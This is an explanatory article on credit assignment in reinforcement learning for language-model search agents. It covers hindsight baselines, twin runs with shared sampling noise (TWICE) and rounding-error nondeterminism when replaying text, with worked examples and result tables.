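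The precise query appears in half of all episodes but in about 55% (0.30/0.55) of the successful ones. It therefore gets a weight of +0.083 after a success and 0 after a failure, so a failed episode no longer counts against it. Its average weight is +0.05, the same as the ordinary advantage. An action that doesn't affect the outcome, such as a remark that a teammate ignores, is equally common among successes and failures, so its weight is exactly zero in every episode.

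In practice, a trained classifier estimates P(a | x, G), and its errors carry over into the update. Dividing by a small probability can also make the weights very noisy, so this method does not guarantee less noise than an ordinary baseline.

### A baseline that uses the future

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate their approach with Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. An ordinary baseline is set for a teammate of average strength, so the win reinforces Alice's mistakes. By the end of the game Alice knows how good Megan is, and the baseline can take Megan's ability into account because nothing Alice did affected it.

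Suppose Megan is equally likely to be strong or weak, and Alice plays well half the time:

| Megan | Chance of winning if Alice plays well | Chance of winning if Alice plays badly | Baseline once Megan's strength is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Weak | 15% | 5% | 0.10 |

The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the ordinary baseline is 0.5. When Megan is strong, a win after bad play has an advantage of +0.5 with the ordinary baseline but only +0.1 with the hindsight baseline. With either baseline, the average advantage is +0.05 for good play and −0.05 for bad play.

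A baseline may use any information from the future that is independent of the action, given the context. Learning that information doesn't change the probability that the agent took any particular action, so the baseline still drops out of the average update. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that the average squared advantage is never larger with such a baseline than with the ordinary value function.

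If the information does reveal something about the action, the baseline includes part of the action's effect. Suppose Megan runs harder when Alice plays badly, and the baseline uses how tired Megan is at the end. In the extreme case, you can tell from her tiredness exactly how Alice played. When Megan is strong, the baseline is then 0.95 after good play and 0.85 after bad play, so both have an average advantage of zero and Alice learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of "learned helplessness", in which the agent treats the outcome as pure chance.

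Their algorithm learns which information is safe to use. One network summarizes the whole episode, and another predicts the return from that summary. A third predicts the action from the summary, and training penalizes the summary if it makes the action easier to predict than the policy's own probabilities do.

The first test was a bandit in which the agent saw a number from −10 to 10 and had to choose the same number. Its reward was the negative squared error plus random noise, and it then received feedback that mixed the number, its choice and the noise. As the noise grew, an ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the hindsight baseline was almost unaffected. With very little noise, the hindsight baseline did slightly worse than with more noise, because its summary still contained traces of the action and it attributed part of the result to chance. Weakening the penalty on those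 traces made performance much worse, as the theory predicts.

In the second test, the agent could pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and then open a door for a reward of 1 if it had the key. In the harder version, the apples in an episode were either all worth 1 or all worth 10, so their total was 10 or 100, which hid the door's small reward. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the hindsight baseline solved the task quickly and consistently. Two versions of hindsight credit assignment did worse than the hindsight baseline. They also struggled with the easier version, in which every apple was worth 1, while the actor-critic solved it perfectly.

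The third test mixed several tasks within each episode, so that the reward for a choice arrived after the agent had worked on other tasks. The agent trained with the hindsight baseline solved all the tasks within 500 million steps, while the actor-critic agent had solved only those with large rewards after two billion. All the tests used small simulated worlds, and Mesnard and colleagues left larger ones to future research.

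*Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* (Meulemans et al., 2023) asks directly whether the agent would still have obtained its reward under another action, given the same luck. Its method, like the other hindsight methods, has to learn an approximate answer.

### Replaying an episode with the same noise

An exact comparison has three steps: finding out what the chance events were, changing the action, and working out what would have happened with the same chance events. The first step is usually the hardest. For a language model, however, a computer generates the chance events and can reproduce them. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) uses this reproducibility to train search agents with a method called TWICE, short for twin-world credit estimation.

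TWICE samples each token by adding a random number to every candidate's log-probability and picking the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Fixing the random numbers fixes the choice of token and, if the search engine and grader are deterministic, the whole episode.

The same noise also tends to produce the same word in slightly different contexts. Suppose the model gives "film" a probability of 60% and "movie" 40%, and the noise is 0.2 for "film" and 1.0 for "movie". Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives totals of −0.31 and +0.08, so the model writes "movie", which has the higher total. If a different earlier query changes the probabilities to 65% and 35%, the totals become −0.23 and −0.05, and the model still writes "movie". The two runs choose the same word 95% of the time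 with shared noise, compared with 53% with fresh noise.

TWICE estimates the credit for a turn, which is some reasoning followed by a search or an answer, in four steps:

1. It runs the episode normally. A formula generates the noise for each token from the episode, the turn, the line and the position in the line.
2. At the chosen turn, it samples an alternative from the same policy with fresh noise.
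3. It carries out the alternative and lets the agent finish, using the original noise for all later turns.
4. It subtracts the reward of this second run, the "twin", from the reward of the original.

TWICE doesn't run a twin when the alternative is identical to the original, because the difference is then zero. By the end of training, this happened with 29% of alternatives. TWICE also compares only some of the turns, favouring those where a twin takes little compute and a logistic model predicts a different outcome. It then divides the credit by the probability of choosing that turn, which keeps the average correct.

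In one example, an agent had to say which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. It looked up each magazine in turn and answered correctly. A twin run with the same luck replaced the first query with one that named both magazines and still reached the right answer, so the first query got zero credit. A comparison with fresh luck gave that query +1 because the alternative run happened to stop early and fail. Another twin answered immediately instead of making the second search and got the answer wrong, so the second search got +1.

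### The same average with less noise

Sharing the noise does not change the average credit. The noise for later turns is independent of both the original decision and the alternative, so each run, taken by itself, is an ordinary sample from the policy. The original run has an expected reward of Q(s, a), and the twin has an expected reward of V(s) because the policy chose the alternative. The average difference is Q(s, a) − V(s), the ordinary advantage.

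The shared noise affects only how the two rewards vary together. If U is the original reward and U′ the twin's, then

Var(U − U′) = Var(U) + Var(U′) − 2 Cov(U, U′) = (1 − ρ) × (variance with fresh noise)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the two runs are unrelated and 1 if the difference between their rewards never varies.

In the opening example, suppose one random number u between 0 and 1 represents all the luck after the query. The precise query succeeds when u is below 0.6 and the vague one when u is below 0.5. When the agent used the precise query and the alternative is the vague one, the credits are:

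| Noise after the query | Credit of +1 | Credit of 0 | Credit of −1 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 30% | 50% | 20% | +0.10 | 0.49 |
| Shared | 10% | 90% | 0% | +0.10 | 0.09 |

Here ρ is 0.82. In the failed episode, u was above 0.6, so the vague query would have failed too, and the precise query gets zero credit instead of −0.55. Half the time the alternative is also the precise query and the credit is zero, so the overall average is +0.05.

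With shared noise, no pair of runs gives a −1, so a single +1 makes the total positive, and 29 pairs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With fresh noise, it takes about 130 pairs for a 95% chance that the total is positive. If the gap between the queries were one percentage point instead of ten, the figures would be about 300 and 13,500. Surio and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail rewards, the number of pairs needed grows with 1/Δ under shared noise and 1/Δ² under fresh noise, where Δ is the size of the effect, provided that runs with shared noise rarely differ in the wrong direction.

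### Fewer wrong signs, but more ties

Surio and colleagues tested how accurately each method assigned credit to 1,036 decisions by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They estimated the true advantage of each decision from 128 extra runs, then counted how often each method's credit had the wrong sign among the 612 decisions with an estimated advantage of at least 0.05 in absolute value.

| Method | Comparison | Wrong sign |
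|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Other answers to the same question | 31.8% |
| CRR | One alternative, with fresh luck | 21.7% |
| VinePPO | Average of two continuations before and after the turn | 18.6% |
| TWICE | One alternative, with the same luck | 6.9% |

Much of the fall from 21.7% to 6.9% comes from ties, which replace wrong signs with zeros. In training, 71% of TWICE's pairs were ties, compared with 48% of CRR's. With a single pair and pass/fail rewards, sharing the noise removes as many correct signs as wrong ones. In the table of fresh and shared noise, both the +1s and the −1s fall by 20 percentage points. If a coin flip decided each tie, fresh and shared noise would both give the right sign 55% of the time.

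Surio and colleagues report the same result in a small artificial search task. With one pair per decision, comparing twins gave the right sign 56% of the time, and comparing independent runs gave it 57% of the time. With 16 pairs, twins gave the right sign 89% of the time and independent runs 76%. TWICE uses one pair per decision, so it benefits only when training averages over many decisions. A tie then contributes nothing, whereas a random +1 or −1 adds noise that other samples must cancel. The measured ρ was 0.57, which leaves the difference between twins with 43% of the variance of the difference between independent runs.

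The reference advantages are also uncertain. Each is the difference between two averages of 64 runs, with a standard error of up to 0.09, so some of the 612 probably have the wrong sign.

### Results in training

Surio and colleagues trained the agents to answer questions using up to four searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks, over three runs. The AT²PO method compares branches of a search tree.

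| Method | Tokens per update, relative to GRPO | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 37.4% | 42.0% |
| GRPO, twice as many answers | 2.0 | 38.1% | 42.7% |
| CRR | 1.7 | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| VinePPO | 3.2 | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| AT²PO | 1.0 | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| TWICE | 1.7 | 42.7% | 46.5% |

TWICE generated 68% fewer extra tokens than VinePPO, or 47% fewer tokens in total, and each update took 152 seconds, compared with 262 for VinePPO. AT²PO competes more closely with TWICE on token use. When Surio and colleagues limited TWICE to 1.2 times GRPO's tokens, the 3B model scored 40.9%, about the same as AT²PO with no extra tokens.

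Holding luck fixed by sharing the noise accounts for only 1.5 of the 5.3 points that TWICE gained over GRPO. With fresh noise and everything else unchanged, the 3B model scored 41.2%, so the other 3.8 points came from comparing individual turns and choosing well which ones to compare. Sharing noise between the branches of a different tree method, Tree-GRPO, raised its score by a similar amount, from 40.5% to 41.8%, without using more tokens.

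TWICE adds the twin credit to GRPO's advantage for the whole episode. In the opening example, the precise query gets zero credit from its twin but still gets GRPO's negative advantage, so training discourages it after the failure. The 6.9% error rate seems to apply to the twin credit alone, since it stayed the same when Surio and colleagues removed GRPO's advantage. Removing it lowered the 3B model's score to 41.7%, partly because many turns have no twin and so received no signal.

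An agent that answers before it has enough evidence is sometimes right by luck, and GRPO then reinforces the early answer. On questions that need several searches, premature answers caused 19.0 failures per 100 questions after GRPO and 8.8 after TWICE. Failures in which the agent found all the evidence but still answered wrongly were more common after TWICE, at 16.4 per 100 compared with 12.6 after GRPO. Crediting searches more accurately does not teach a model to reason about what it finds. These figures come from 200 failed episodes per method.

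All the models in the study had 14 billion parameters or fewer. TWICE led AT²PO by 2.2 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.4 points with 14 billion. It also did better than the alternatives in ALFWorld and in a simulated online shop. Surio and colleagues have not tested agents that make dozens of searches, and their results come from a single preprint.

### When the luck no longer matches

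Shared noise helps only while the two runs stay similar. ρ was 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect on the outcome and 0.21 for those with an advantage above 0.4 in absolute value. This is convenient because large effects are easy to detect even with noisy comparisons.

Luck is harder to hold fixed over long episodes. If the two runs' next-token distributions differ by 0.1 percentage points at every step, the guaranteed minimum chance that the runs remain identical falls from 82% over 100 tokens to about 14% over 1,000. Raising the limit from four searches to eight lowered ρ from 0.57 to 0.50.

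Unpredictable tools have a similar effect. When Surio and colleagues replaced each retrieved passage with a random one 30% of the time, ρ fell to 0.36. TWICE scored 40.8% in that test, still above CRR's 39.1%. As with C3's reruns, random results from a tool only add noise, but a tool that the first run has permanently changed can bias the credit. Developers can store web pages so that both runs use the same ones, but they cannot replay every real-world action.

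### Which luck counts as the same

A twin run needs a rule for deciding which piece of noise goes with which token. Surio and colleagues compared several rules with the 3B model:

| Rule for matching later noise | ρ | Wrong sign | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, line and position in the line | 0.57 | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Turn and position in the turn | 0.49 | 8.6% | 42.3% |
| Number of tokens since the start of the episode | 0.29 | 14.8% | 41.6% |
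| No match (fresh noise) | 0.02 | 20.4% | 41.2% |

Under the third rule, an alternative query that is one token longer than the original shifts all the noise after it, so later turns no longer get the same noise as in the original. The accuracy gap between the first two rules is about as large as the variation between repeat runs.

All of these rules give the correct average credit, but they can assign different credit to the same episode. Suppose the vague query succeeded when u was above 0.5 instead of below it. Its success rate would still be 50%, but the failed episode, with u above 0.6, would have succeeded with the vague query, so the precise query would get −1 instead of 0. The precise query's average credit would still be +0.10, but the variance would be 0.89, which is higher than with fresh noise.

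The policy's probabilities don't determine which counterfactual answer is right. Mesnard and colleagues make the same point in causal terms, noting that several causal models can produce identical data but imply different counterfactual outcomes. Surio and colleagues describe a twin as the exact answer to what would have happened in the episode, but it is exact only for their way of generating and matching the noise. In training, this ambiguity affects the variance but not the target. It matters more if a developer uses a single twin to explain why an agent failed.

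### Imperfect replays

Even with identical noise, rerunning the same text can produce different results. The order in which the software running a language model does its arithmetic depends on which other requests it is handling and on whether it generated a passage token by token or processed it all at once. The resulting tiny rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and all later tokens may then differ.

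*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on grade-school math problems. Matteson chose tokens where the model's top two options were close, forced either the original token or the best alternative, and sampled several continuations of each. The credit was the difference in success rate between the two sets of continuations. He calculated it three times with the same random seeds. The first two passes resumed from the internal state that the software had saved while writing the solution. The third fed the text back in as a new prompt, which is how published methods usually restart from the middle of a response.

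The table shows how often the credit's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass. It leaves out decisions where every pass gave zero credit.

| Model and setting | Second pass from the saved state | Text fed back in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 continuations | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 16 continuations | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 1 continuation without random sampling | 13.8% | 40.2% |
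| Phi-4-mini, 4 continuations | 20.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 continuations, with fixed-order arithmetic | 0% | 0% |

In every setting with ordinary arithmetic, feeding the text back in raised disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points. Most changes were between zero and a nonzero value. Credit switched between positive and negative in at most 6.2% of cases. The differences disappeared completely when the software's arithmetic no longer depended on how it grouped requests (last row), which confirms that this dependence was the cause. Matteson recommends this fix, although it makes the software somewhat slower.

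The errors showed no clear tendency to raise or lower the credit, so they do little harm to methods that average over many decisions. They matter more for methods that select individual "critical" tokens. With four continuations on Qwen2.5 7B, the overlap between the selected tokens (where 1 means identical sets) was 0.84 for the first and second passes and 0.68 for the first and third.

Matteson did not test TWICE, and he studied only one kind of task, at tokens where the model was close to undecided. He also develops a tool for saving a model's internal state, one of the remedies he discusses. In TWICE, rounding errors would make a twin drift from the original sooner, which would lower ρ. The measured ρ of 0.57 already includes the effect of any such drift in those experiments, so fixed-order arithmetic might raise it.
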